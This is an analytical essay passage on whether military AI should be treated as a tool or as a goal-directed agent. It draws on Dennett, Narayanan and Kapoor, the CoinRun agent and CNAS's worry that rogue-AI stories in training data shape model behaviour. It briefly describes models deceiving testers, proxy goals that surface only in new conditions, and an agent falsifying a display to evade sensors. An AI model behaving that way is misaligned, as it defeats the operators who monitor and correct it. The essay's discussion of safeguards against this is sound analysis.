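In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about goals without imagining a mind. He described three ways to predict what something will do: from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or from the assumption that it will act sensibly on its beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance and held that it is justified when it predicts behaviour reliably. A person playing against a chess program can't trace its circuits, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything.

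Karnofsky calls it a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something, and notes that anyone can fit a goal to a program's past behaviour, including that of Google Maps. That is true, but a goal fitted afterwards can still be useful if it also predicts behaviour in new situations, as "go right" did for the CoinRun agent.

Dennett's standard also limits how much psychological language an observer should use. Correctly predicting that an agent will seek a passing score does not justify calling it ambitious or afraid of failing, because those descriptions imply further predictions that need their own evidence. Used this carefully, the intentional stance removes most of the objection to talking about goals, though officers in a hurry may be less careful.

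### Ordinary failures first

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known general case for treating AI as a tool in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They regard catastrophic misalignment as much more speculative than other risks, and see models' occasional deception of their testers as an engineering problem. They think the main defences belong where people use AI: limited permissions, monitoring and systems that fail safely.

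The military record gives the tool framing considerable support. Ordinary errors explain most of what the public knows about the Patriot failures and the strike on the school in Minab, and nobody has traced a death in war to a goal that a machine learned in training. An official with money for one project would probably save more lives by correcting target databases than by studying a language model's weights.

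Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. Their expectation of slow, careful adoption also fits badly with the Pentagon's plan to field new commercial models within 30 days of release. They argue that people are unlikely to give a system control over anything important until it has proved itself on less important work. Such trials should expose many bad systems, but not a proxy goal that affects behavior only when conditions change.

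Some safeguards address both ordinary faults and wrong goals, so the two concerns compete for effort less than the debate suggests. An independent sensor that an agent can't move would reveal a false display, whether the display is broken or the agent is manipulating it. Narrow permissions limit the harm from bugs and wrong goals alike. Specialised work, such as examining a model's internal activity, does compete for effort. An army could resolve much of that conflict by setting the budget for such work by type of system, spending almost nothing on it for a missile and much more for a cyber agent that works alone for hours.

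### Stories that models learn from

Talk of rogue AI might also help to produce the behaviour it describes. The evidence, as CNAS describes it, concerns examples in the text that language models learn from, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *Space Odyssey* series, and researchers' own discussions of misalignment.

The mechanism is plausible because a model trained to continue text also learns how the characters in it behave. Gwern took this more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. If a prompt resembles the opening of a story about a military computer that turns on its operators, the most likely continuation may be one in which the computer does so.

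This is a reason to be careful with training data, but a weak reason to avoid discussing wrong goals. CNAS suggests that developers filter out such examples or otherwise allow for them, but not rely on that alone. The marking step that Bengio and colleagues propose would deal with the problem more directly, because a model would learn that somebody wrote a story in which a computer killed its crew, not that computers behave this way. The evidence also concerns stories of misbehaviour, so it does not show that calling AI a tool would make models behave better.

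Defence institutions could avoid most of the downside anyway. They don't have to publish their plans for testing whether a system pursues the wrong goals, and a document that stays on a classified network is unlikely to end up in a commercial model's training data.
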